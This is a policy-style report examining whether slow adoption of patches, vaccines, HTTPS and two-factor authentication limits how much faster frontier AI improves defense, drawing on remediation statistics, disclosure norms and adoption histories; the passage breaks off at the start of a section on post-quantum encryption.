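# Whether slow adoption limits what faster AI can do for defense

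## What is the claim that adoption, not capability, limits defense?

Defenders use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, to design vaccines and drugs, and to detect intrusions or outbreaks early. A common argument against slowing AI down is that delaying stronger models would also delay this protection. One reply is that a new defense protects nobody until people have tested it, approved it, bought it and put it to use. If those steps take up most of the time needed to get a defense in place, a better model might not bring protection much sooner.

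China's Covid-19 vaccines are an example of a defense that was available before it was widely used by the people who needed it most. After its first lockdowns, China suppressed the virus, and for about two years people could travel freely inside the country. Vaccines became available in that period, but uptake among the elderly stayed low, and a wave of deaths followed when the government ended its "zero Covid" policy. *Beyond Glasswing*, by the AI policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), uses this example to warn people who defend computer networks. The Chinese vaccines were also less potent than the mRNA vaccines used in the West, so both better vaccines and wider vaccination would have helped. Many real cases likewise involve limits on both capability and adoption, and much of the dispute is about how much each one matters.

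### From discovery to protection

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of attack through it. Defense starts when someone finds the vulnerability, perhaps with the help of an AI model. The next step is triage, which means checking that the flaw is real, judging what an attacker could do with it, and deciding how soon it needs attention. The software's developers then write a patch, a code change that removes the vulnerability, and test it, because a careless patch can break a working system. Ee and Kraprayoon mention the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

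Once the developers release the patch, every organization that runs the software has to test it against its own mix of programs, find a time when it can tolerate an interruption, and install it. Removing a vulnerability from systems in use is called remediation, and how long it takes depends largely on the team. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a modern team with automated tools may patch in hours, while a team that looks after an old, manually installed application may need months. Some factories cannot patch at all without stopping production.

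Until an organization finishes patching, it is in its exposure window, the time during which a given system still has a vulnerability that attackers can use. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server common in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two vulnerabilities that had become public four days earlier, and the campaign broke into 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. Sometimes the window opens before there is a patch to install, as with a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public. In one such case the paper describes, from October 2026, attempts to exploit two flaws in the web programming language PHP began twelve hours before the fix appeared.

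A vaccine has to go through more stages. Researchers identify the pathogen, choose the part of it that the immune system should learn to recognize, design a candidate, and test it in cells and animals. Clinical trials follow, first in small groups to check safety and dose, then in much larger ones to learn whether the vaccine prevents disease. A regulator reviews the results. Manufacturers then have to produce the vaccine in quantity, governments or insurers have to pay for it, clinics have to give it, and people have to agree to take it. Vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against biological, chemical or radiological threats are called medical countermeasures. Other biological defenses don't need clinical trials but still have to be rolled out. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles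 of protective equipment and better disease monitoring.

Capability here means what a model can do when asked, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption means everything between a working defense and its use where people need it, including testing, approval, purchase and installation. An adoption bottleneck is a step in adoption that limits how much protection people get, however good the earlier steps become. The boundary between capability and adoption is a little less clear in medicine, because clinical trials count as adoption under this definition but are also how people find out whether a candidate drug or vaccine works, and many don't.

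### The argument in four premises

Frontier AI means the most capable models in existence at a given time. The argument then runs:

1. Protection requires adoption.
2. Adoption is slow.
3. More capable AI does little to speed adoption up.
4. So a delay in frontier AI removes little protection.

The steps of this argument come from different writers, several of whom reject its conclusion, and the argument as a whole is best credited to nobody. The question it answers is rather neglected. In September, Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time if developers stopped or heavily slowed frontier training, and had not seen a great analysis of it.

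The claim that protection requires adoption is close to a truism. Its best-known general form is in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than when developers build it.

The same essay is a main source for the view that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They often cite electricity, whose gains hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factories benefited only after their owners rearranged the whole floor around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably expect even more caution where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software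 company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which nobody can know in advance. Defenders now face a version of this problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard quality assurance for AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors.

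Many organizations are slow to adopt security measures, even those that don't involve AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a large class of "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, understaff their security teams and patch late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release.

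The two bodies of evidence concern different things. Narayanan and Kapoor write about organizations adopting AI itself. But a hospital can benefit from AI without using it, by installing a patch for a flaw that the software's maker found with a model. Frontier AI can therefore help ordinary institutions through a handful of capable firms, even if those institutions are many years from using such models themselves. The benefit then depends on how fast patches and vaccines spread, and the history of electric factories has little bearing on that.

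Narayanan and Kapoor again give the plainest statement of the premise that capability does little to speed adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that barriers to diffusion "won't be overcome through capability improvement". They are writing about the economy there and do not themselves extend the point to defense. Their reason, that many limits lie outside the AI system, partly carries over. A drug trial, for example, has to run on people, and societies will not (and in their view should not) let experimenters scale up such trials as fast as software. The support from security is more provisional. Ee and Kraprayoon judged in June 2026 that frontier AI was "for now" much better at easing the discovery of vulnerabilities than the development of patches, but that judgment could go out of date quickly as the tools change. Narayanan and Kapoor also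 concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively.

The conclusion, that delay removes little protection, has the fewest defenders. Beren (2026) comes close to it with a different argument in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*. Beren argues that a well-targeted pause would stop only dangerous work, such as automated AI research and long-horizon coding, and would leave scientific systems like the protein-structure model AlphaFold alone. Such a pause might spare much of vaccine design, but it would still affect cyber defense because, as Murphy and Stone point out, skill at writing and understanding code translates directly into skill at finding vulnerabilities.

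Slow adoption also doesn't show by itself that the timing of new fixes matters little. If defenders already have a backlog, with more fixes waiting than they can install, then getting new ones later does them little harm. But if each fix simply takes a year to install, a fix that arrives a year late protects people a year late.

### The opposing view

People who think delay would be harmful can point first to the flaws and cures that weaker models miss. Installing patches promptly doesn't protect a system from a vulnerability that no defender has found. A discovery can also come early enough that nobody has to adopt a fix. Murphy and Stone recount how Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a database engine, that human reviewers had overlooked. The bug was fixed before release, so SQLite's users didn't have to install a patch.

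Stronger models may also help with adoption itself. Ee and Kraprayoon's list of tools that developers could build includes automated patching, triage and tracking which machines run which software. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, the first being that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. Stratechery's *Autonomy and Innovation* argues that models able to attack existing infrastructure are already widely available, so the only viable defense is to give defenders the best models.

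This reply is strongest for organizations that adopt quickly. Large technology companies can soon turn a new technique into working protection, and some of that protection extends to the people who use their phones and servers. For these companies, capability may well be what limits defense. The reply is weaker for a water utility with one overworked administrator. An estimate of the harm from delay has to cover both kinds of organization.

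### Three things people call "slowing AI"

Halting training means developers stop making stronger models for a time. The Future of Life Institute's open letter after the release of GPT-4 asked for a six-month halt. During a halt nobody has the stronger model, including its would-be developer, but people can keep using existing models and building with them. A halt can delay progress by less than its own length. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that final training runs take only about a tenth of the computing power used for AI research and development. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, so progress afterward is faster than it would otherwise have been, an effect known as overhang. Some proposals are milder. Dean Ball, who signed a 2026 letter on "pacing" the frontier, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much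 faster than today's, in a remark reproduced in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts moving effort from risky projects to other work as a way of slowing dangerous AI, which might leave some defensive research untouched.

Postponing release is different because the model already exists, so its developer can still run it on important software and report what it finds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes measures that affect which capabilities developers create from measures, such as releasing a model in stages, that affect who gets those capabilities and when.

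In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of organizations under the name Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon had described a similar scheme in an earlier report, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), and coined the term differential access. They use it broadly for shaping access to AI cyber capabilities to favor defense, which includes keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and actively getting useful tools to defenders. In this section the term means only giving defenders a capable model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. Restrictions can also apply to defenders. Stratechery complains that US government directives effectively barred them from using the models Fable and Sol for cybersecurity.

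The four premises are about delay, meaning the later arrival of more capable models. The central case is a halt in training, and a postponed release is similar. Restricted access is different because the right restriction can give defenders a strong model while keeping it from attackers.

### A claim about cost

If all four premises are true, delay would deprive defenders of only a little protection. Whether delay is wise also depends on how much harm it would prevent, how much it would slow medicine and economic growth, whether governments could enforce it, and how large an overhang would build up. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and oppose delay for these other reasons, or think delay would deprive defenders of a lot of protection and still favor it for fear of losing control of AI systems.

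Narayanan and Kapoor are among the strongest proponents of the view that adoption is slow, but they don't conclude that AI development should be restricted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that restrictions could backfire, because defenders would lose tools for finding bugs in critical systems while determined adversaries trained their own. They prefer resilience, which means building society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they explain that they base their forecast of slow change in the labor market on slow diffusion, but base their view of misuse on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that an attacker can do harm without going through an organization's slow adoption process.

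Kapoor and Narayanan allow that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But they think open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by only months, so holding capabilities back for longer would require ever heavier controls on companies that have harmed nobody. They would rather spend the effort on getting defenses adopted, through AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, wider rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They admit that governments have been poor at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they expect that continued neglect will push policymakers toward more onerous and less effective restrictions.

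## How long does a software fix take to reach the machines that need it?

In 2023, criminals were stealing from online traders through a flaw in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files. They posted archives on trading forums in which clicking a harmless-looking file, such as a picture, ran a hidden script. The security firm Group-IB found the flaw in July while studying the malware and told WinRAR's maker, which released a repaired version on August 2, about three weeks later. The flaw became public on August 23. In *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), Qualys, which sells tools for finding and patching vulnerabilities, reports that organizations then took an average of 137 days to fix it. Attackers had been using the flaw for 110 days before it became public, so systems were exposed for an average of 247 days. A year after disclosure, roughly 15 percent of vulnerable systems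 still lacked the fix.

Installing the fix took roughly six times as long as making it. WinRAR is a rather extreme case, because it doesn't update itself and someone has to put the new version on every machine. But most software used by organizations goes through a similar sequence, with waiting at every stage.

### From a private report to a working patch

Whoever finds a flaw must first show that it is real, usually by building a small demonstration that triggers it. The software maker's security staff then repeat the demonstration and work out which versions have the flaw. This is skilled work, and a false alarm can take as long to check as a real flaw. In *Security Stagflation*, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security blames a backlog of reports for the closure of two programs that accepted them, one for cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, and one run by the company HackerOne.

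People who find a flaw normally report it privately to the software's maker, so that attackers don't learn of it before there is a fix. The deadline for publishing the details has to be short enough that the maker can't ignore the report for years, but long enough for people to act before the details come out. The usual compromise is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. Under the rules Project Zero adopted in 2021, the maker has 90 days to release a patch. If it meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If it misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, although it may allow two more weeks when a patch is nearly ready. For a flaw that attackers already use, the maker gets seven days.

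This is a convention, not a law, and others set different deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between the people who find flaws and the makers of the software, defaults to 45 days. All these deadlines put pressure only on the maker. A hospital that hasn't installed the patch by day 120 faces no penalty under them, but attackers can now read how the flaw works. They may already know, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed.

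Within those 90 days the maker's engineers have to find the underlying mistake, look for copies of it elsewhere in the code, repeat the fix in every older version they still support, and check that nothing else breaks. Some of the delay is deliberate: Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month so that customers can plan for them, and a patch that is ready a day late may be held for four weeks.

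A fix to a shared software library takes an extra step to reach customers, because the maker of each product that contains the library has to release its own update first. In 2025 Project Zero began publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details, partly to give these makers time to prepare.

### From the patch to the machine

A public notice comes out with the patch, and many organizations then look to the US National Vulnerability Database for a severity score and a list of affected products. Eclypsium (2026), a firm specializing in hardware and network device security, reports that NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, said in April 2026 that it would stop adding this information to most entries. NIST cited a 263 percent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025.

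Each organization's IT staff now have to find which of their machines have the flaw. A scanner can do this, but only for machines that someone has set it up to check. The staff try the patch on a few machines, get approval for the change, and wait for a maintenance window, often a weekend night, when a restart won't interrupt anyone. They install the patch in batches so that a bad one doesn't break every machine at once. Then they scan again, because some installations fail and others don't take effect until someone restarts the machine. If attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out, someone also has to look for intruders, since a patch doesn't remove anyone already inside.

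### What Verizon measured

The best-known figures on this last stage are in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025. That period ended more than five months before Anthropic gave a small group of defenders its Mythos model, so the figures are best read as a baseline from before the strongest vulnerability-finding models arrived. In a press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026), Verizon says its data predate the latest frontier models and advises organizations to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds more flaws.

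The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organizations fully remediated only 26 percent of these vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the sample included more than 13,000 organizations and that the median organization had 16 of the listed vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11.

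The 26 percent understates how much organizations fixed, because Verizon appears to count a vulnerability as fully remediated only when an organization has fixed it on every affected machine. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a security company's summary of the full report, gives the share that organizations hadn't fixed at all as 16 percent, which leaves 58 percent partly fixed. Qualys, which supplied records for Verizon's analysis, counts each vulnerability on each machine separately, and by that count organizations closed 91 percent.

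These numbers are consistent, because a few unpatched machines are enough to produce a low rate of full remediation. Suppose an organization has 14 machines with a certain flaw, and each has a 91 percent chance of getting the patch, independently of the others. The chance that all 14 get it is 0.91^14, or about 27 percent. In reality, unpatched machines tend to cluster in certain organizations and products, so the exact calculation is more complicated.

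The 32-day and 43-day figures may not measure the same thing. GreyNoise (2025), a firm that monitors attacks across the internet, summarized the previous edition and gave a median of 32 days for edge devices (the firewalls and remote-access gateways at the boundary of a network) and 38 days for the whole catalog. If 38 days is the right comparison, patching slowed by five days, not eleven. The fall from 38 to 26 percent doesn't have this problem, because GreyNoise gives the 38 percent figure for the whole catalog.

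### Overload or a built-in wait?

Over the same period, the number of CISA-listed vulnerabilities on individual machines in Qualys' records rose 78 percent, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organizations closed 480.2 million of them, up 68 percent from 285.1 million, but fixes made before CISA had listed the flaw grew by only 30 percent. The median time from detection to repair stayed at 9 days for the vulnerabilities that organizations fixed, but 35 percent of listed vulnerabilities were still open 28 days after listing, compared with 27 percent a year earlier.

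Teams that do more work than ever, at the same pace, and still fall behind seem to be limited by throughput, the number of items they can process in a given time, rather than by effort. If a team can patch 100 machines a week and 80 need it, every machine gets its patch. If 150 need it, the team patches 100 as promptly as before and 50 go into the backlog. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, said at its launch that telling teams to patch faster now amounts to asking the impossible.

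The case for a hard limit is weaker than that, though. Organizations raised their output by two thirds in one year, so any cap can move. The year before, they cut the share of vulnerabilities still open at 28 days from 35 to 27 percent even though the load more than doubled. The overload explanation therefore depends heavily on one bad year. The steady 9-day median is also weak evidence that teams kept up their pace, because it leaves out every machine that nobody had fixed yet. And the number of vulnerabilities on machines is a poor measure of work, since one monthly Windows update can close many.

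Some of the delay looks more like a fixed lag that applies to every fix, however few there are, than a result of overload. In each of the four years Qualys studied, between 58 and 64 percent of vulnerabilities were still open a week after detection, although the workload grew almost eightfold. If overload caused all of the delay, the share fixed in the first week should have shrunk. Qualys attributes the limit on first-week fixes to testing, approval, maintenance windows and the order in which machines have to be updated. Its conclusion that only automated patching can overcome this limit is plausible, but Qualys sells automated patching.

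Both kinds of waiting are probably real, so the timing of new patches can still matter despite the backlog. Organizations closed about two thirds of the vulnerabilities within four weeks of listing. On the machines fixed in that time, a patch released a month earlier would probably have brought protection nearly a month earlier.

### The machines that come last

If an organization fixes half of its remaining vulnerable machines every 43 days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/43). About 23 percent remain vulnerable after 90 days, and almost none after a year. To show how unusual the slowest machines are, the table compares this example with the shares that Qualys found, counting from the day CISA listed each flaw. The comparison is rough because Verizon's 43 days is not strictly a halving time.

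| Days | Still open if half are fixed every 43 days | Still open in Qualys' latest data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 9% |

Real organizations start much faster than the example and then nearly stop. Between day 7 and day 28, they halved the open share. Between day 280 and day 364, it fell only from 9.7 to 9.0 percent, and at that pace the next halving would take about two years. The 9 percent is approximate because some of the flaws had been in the catalog for less than a year when Qualys took its count. It amounts to about 47 million unfixed vulnerabilities.

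Some unfixed flaws are on machines that nobody looks after, such as a server set up for a project that ended, or a laptop that rarely connects to the office network. Others are hard to fix because the flawed code is inside other software. Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a toolkit for building Java applications, took organizations 266 days on average to close, more than five times the median. A flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs and often comes bundled with them, took a median of 530 days.

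Unsupported products may have no patch to install. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, and owners could then pay for extended updates, move to a newer system, or continue without fixes. The owner of an old router or security camera may only be able to replace it or leave it unpatched, particularly if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Replacing a hospital scanner that still works well can be expensive.

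Operators of industrial equipment often can't install a patch as soon as it is released. In a chemical plant or power station, they save patches for planned shutdowns, which may come once a year or less. They often also have to wait for the equipment's manufacturer to approve the patch, because an untested change could interfere with safety functions. In the meantime, they can put the equipment on a separate network, block outside connections to it, or switch off the vulnerable feature.

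Attackers can't always reach an unpatched vulnerability. Qualys found that only a fraction of the vulnerabilities it scored as highly exploitable posed a real risk once it took other protections into account. But where those protections are missing, a model that finds more flaws does little to protect a machine that hasn't received the patches.

### How far the figures apply

Half of all cases take longer than the median, and the median doesn't show how much longer. The 17 edge-device flaws in Verizon's 2025 report had a median time to patch of 32 days, but the security company Tenable found that the average was 209 days, according to KBI.Media's *Tenable Research in Verizon DBIR*. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get into a network, so for many purposes the slower half matters more than the median.

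Verizon's figures also cover only flaws that attackers have already used. Administrators take those flaws most seriously, and US federal agencies have deadlines for fixing them, so ordinary patches probably go in more slowly. A flaw that a defender's AI model finds first usually isn't in the catalog when its patch comes out, so an administrator with a long list of patches has less reason to install that one quickly.

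The samples also leave out many of the organizations that are likely to be slowest. Qualys and Tenable get their data from customers who pay for security tools, so a small firm with no scanner doesn't appear. Qualys also doesn't claim to cover every sector or region. Among the organizations that do appear, results vary by type of product. In *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Tenable reports that more than half of affected machines and systems remained unfixed in nearly every product category, with software development tools the worst.

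For many consumer products, by contrast, 43 days is far too pessimistic. Most browsers and phones install updates automatically, and when a company fixes a flaw in an online service it runs on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once.

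## How long did HTTPS and two-factor authentication take to spread?

A patch fixes one known flaw. General security practices usually take longer to spread than patches do, because every organization or user has to start doing something new. Two well-documented examples are HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, and two-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password at sign-in. Both technologies were ready many years before most people used them.

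### What HTTPS protects

Data sent between a visitor and a website passes through equipment that other people control, such as a café's Wi-Fi router or an internet provider's network. Under plain HTTP, those people can read the page, copy a password typed into it, or insert malicious code. HTTPS sends the data through an encrypted channel. According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), it prevents people along the route from reading the traffic, changing it, or posing as the website.

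A site needs a certificate to prove its identity. In the certificate, an organization called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site's web address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

Even with HTTPS, someone watching the network can often see which site a person visits and roughly how much data moves. HTTPS also doesn't fix flaws in the site itself, such as one that lets an attacker plant a malicious script in a page.

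### Twenty slow years and five fast ones

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s. About twenty years later, in 2014, Firefox users loaded fewer than 30 percent of web pages over it. In *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues use Mozilla's data to show that the share doubled between 2016 and 2019, then flattened, ending 2024 a little above 80 percent. This implies a share of about 40 percent at the start of 2016. The Internet Security Research Group (2025), a nonprofit that issues free certificates, says the rise from below 30 to around 80 percent took about five years, and that the US share has been close to 95 percent for a while.

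Chrome's figures follow the same pattern at higher percentages. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of Chrome page loads over HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020 and has barely changed since.

The speed of HTTPS adoption changed a lot. HTTPS gained an average of at most 1.5 percentage points a year in its first two decades, though much of that growth may have come near the end. It then gained about ten points a year. After that, growth slowed to about half a point a year in Google's data, according to *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* by SIDN, the organization that runs the Dutch .nl domain.

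### Why the published figures disagree

Depending on the source, HTTPS adoption today is 80, 90, 95 or 99 percent. Most of the disagreement comes from what people count.

The share of page loads that use HTTPS depends partly on how people browse, even when they read the same pages. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each run a Google search, which uses HTTPS, and then read the same nine results, all on HTTP sites. One opens every result in a new tab, so one of the ten page loads, or 10 percent, uses HTTPS. The other presses the back button after each result and reloads Google each time, so about 50 percent of the page loads use HTTPS.

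Network companies count requests instead. Loading a single page can trigger hundreds of requests, one for each image or script, so complicated pages count for more. Other surveys count websites, so an abandoned hobby site counts as much as Google. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compiles recent figures for requests and sites, mostly from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The table shows them beside the Firefox and Dutch figures.

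| What is counted | Share using HTTPS | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox page loads, older series | just over 80% | end of 2024 |
| Firefox page loads, newer measurement | about 92% | early 2025 |
| Requests to Cloudflare from people | 98.9% | July–September 2026 |
| Requests to Cloudflare from automated programs | 88.3% | July–September 2026 |
| All requests to Cloudflare | 95.1% | July–September 2026 |
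| Websites that use HTTPS by default | about 90% | 2026 |
| .nl websites with a valid certificate | 48% | about 2024 |

The two Firefox rows differ because the older series handled errors, redirects and stored pages in ways that undercount HTTPS. The newer measurement covers more than 140 million users, and 5.5 percent of their page loads went to local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which it is hard to get a trusted certificate. Without those, the HTTPS share is about 97 percent, close to Chrome's figure. The Dutch number is low because about 30 percent of .nl names are parked, meaning someone has registered them without building a real site.

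Comparisons between countries are less reliable than the global trend. Canada is ahead of Nigeria in Mozilla's data, 97.1 percent to 83.6, but behind it in Cloudflare's, 96.9 percent to 99.7. Cloudflare's data covers only sites that use its network, and Mozilla's comes from Firefox users, who aren't typical of everyone online, so neither ranking is strong evidence.

In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, but among roughly a million websites, only 40 percent offered it at all and 10 percent used it by default. A few popular sites can protect most page views even when most site owners have done nothing. Counting sites is therefore a better way to learn how many organizations have adopted a defense, though counting page loads better shows how safe an average visit is.

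### What ended the slow phase

In the early years, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand, and remember to replace it before it expired. Let's Encrypt, the Internet Security Research Group's certificate authority, made certificates free and automated the work. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt checks that whoever runs the server controls the address, for example by asking the program to place a certain file on the site. If the check succeeds, the program installs the certificate and later renews it.

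Let's Encrypt issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015, its millionth in March 2016 and its hundred-millionth in June 2017. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, partly because the website builders Squarespace and Shopify had connected their systems to it. When a website builder switches to HTTPS, the shop owners who use it get HTTPS without having to know about certificates.

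Let's Encrypt arrived around the time HTTPS was growing fastest, but HTTPS was already spreading. On one network link in Japan that Felt and colleagues examined, HTTPS rose from around 20 to around 40 percent of web traffic between January 2014 and January 2017, and nearly two years of that period came before the first Let's Encrypt certificate. Cloudflare had also started giving its customers free certificates in 2014 (Cloudflare 2026), and the largest sites could always afford to buy them. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and website builders, and the growth among top sites to public demand and new browser features that work only over HTTPS. If they are right, Let's Encrypt probably increased the number of protected sites more than the share of protected page views.

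Browser makers and search engines also applied pressure. Google began ranking HTTPS sites very slightly higher in its search results. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people who were about to type passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages, and Chrome later labeled every HTTP page "Not Secure". These warnings came after the steep rise had begun, so they can't have started it, though they may have kept it going. Their effect on visitors was probably small. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, say research shows that people can miss such labels, which appear only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. Site owners may have cared more, since the label made their pages look bad. TechnologyChecker points out that automated programs, which see no warnings, still use HTTPS much less than people do. This might mean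 the warnings had some effect, but programs also visit different sites and often run on old code.

Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list most of them and leave open which combination made the difference.

The effect of the US government's order is easier to judge because it applied to only some sites. In June 2015 the White House told federal agencies to use HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016. It also required HSTS, a setting that makes browsers connect to a site only over HTTPS. 18F, a government technology team, tracked about 1,000 main .gov addresses. Their HSTS use rose from 2 percent before the order to 43 percent at the end of 2016, with a sharp jump in the last month. An October 2016 scan of a million popular websites found HSTS on only about 3 percent. HTTPS support grew from a minority of the .gov addresses to a clear majority.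 About 33 percent of the million sites supported HTTPS, roughly the same share as the .gov addresses before the order.

18F concludes that the order was essential. That's probably right for HSTS but less certain for HTTPS in general. Most of the million sites are small, and federal agencies have more staff and money, so other large organizations might be a fairer comparison. Felt and colleagues followed 100 top sites outside Google, and the number that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 between February 2016 and February 2017 without any government order. The federal results also reflect public monitoring and 18F's technical help, as well as the order.

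### Chrome's new default

Browsers could always have refused plain HTTP, but for most of this history that would have broken much of the web. As an intermediate step, Firefox and Chrome offered an optional setting that asks before making an HTTP connection. Only about two million Firefox users ever turned on Mozilla's version, and about a third of them later turned it off.

In 2026 Google made Chrome's warning about HTTP sites the default. It began with the more than one billion users who had chosen Chrome's stronger safety mode, and by October 21 had extended the warning to everyone. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week. Chrome doesn't warn about local addresses, or about HTTP sites that the user has already approved and keeps visiting. Google had waited until HTTPS was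 almost universal, because frequent warnings would have annoyed people and taught them to click through. The default can therefore help move the last few percent of sites to HTTPS, but it couldn't have started the spread of HTTPS.

### Two-factor authentication

With two-factor authentication, a stolen password isn't enough to get into an account. Logging in also requires a second proof of identity, usually a code from a text message or an app, or a small hardware key. Companies were giving employees code-generating tokens in the 1980s, and Google offered two-factor authentication free to ordinary account holders in 2011.

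The best long series on multi-factor authentication comes from Okta, which runs sign-in systems for employers. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) finds that 70 percent of workers at Okta's customers used it in January 2025, after mostly steady yearly increases since 2020. The share across all employers is probably lower, because the figure covers only organizations that already pay for a sign-in service. It also excludes people's private accounts. The rate was 87 percent at technology firms but 42 percent at transportation and warehousing firms. Larger organizations had lower rates than smaller ones, which is a little surprising, since they presumably have bigger security teams.

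The 70 percent also includes users with weak methods. An attacker with a convincing fake sign-in page can ask the victim for both the password and the code, then use them immediately. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys, prevent this. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone or computer that works only with the genuine site, so the user has nothing to type into a fake one. Only 14.0 percent of Okta's workforce users had a phishing-resistant method in January 2025, up from 8.6 percent a year earlier.

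Two-factor authentication has spread much faster where it was required than where it was optional. GitHub, where a large share of the world's programmers keep their code, announced in May 2022 that it would require two-factor authentication for everyone who contributes code by the end of 2023. An attacker who takes over a contributor's account could slip malicious code into software that millions of people use. GitHub phased in the requirement from March 2023, starting with groups whose accounts could do the most damage. According to its *Securing millions of developers through 2FA*, nearly 95 percent of the contributors who were told to enable two-factor authentication in 2023 did so.

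GitHub also reports a 54 percent increase in two-factor use among all active contributors, including many it hadn't yet required to enroll. This is a relative increase, and GitHub doesn't give the starting level. Use could have risen from 20 to 31 percent, which would leave most contributors without the protection, or from 50 to 77 percent.

GitHub spent about a year on research and design before the rollout. It asked people to check their settings 28 days after they signed up, and a quarter of users then fixed a mistake or replaced a lost method. Support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third even as more people used it. GitHub did more than set a deadline, so a company that copied only the deadline might get more locked-out users and more complaints.

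Okta required multi-factor authentication for its customers' administrators in 2024 and reports 100 percent adoption by August 2025. High rates are unsurprising when a company can lock out anyone without a second factor. They show that the people who stayed could comply, but programmers and IT administrators are better at setting up a second factor than most people.

Microsoft is now trying something similar with a much broader group. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026) describes the plan for Entra ID, the system many employers use for work accounts. On September 1, 2026, Microsoft began automatically enabling passkeys for users who relied on text messages or phone calls, and prompting them to set one up. On February 1, 2027, it will end its own text and voice codes. Anyone still using them will then have to register a passkey before signing in, although employers that need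 text messages can arrange them through an outside telecom provider. Apple, Google and Microsoft began promoting passkeys together in 2022, so if the plan holds, passkeys will become a requirement for these users about five years later. It's too early to know how many workers will switch smoothly.

### Post-quantum encryption

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that HTTPS has traditionally used. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when such a machine exists. Post-quantum encryption uses different mathematics that should resist quantum attacks.

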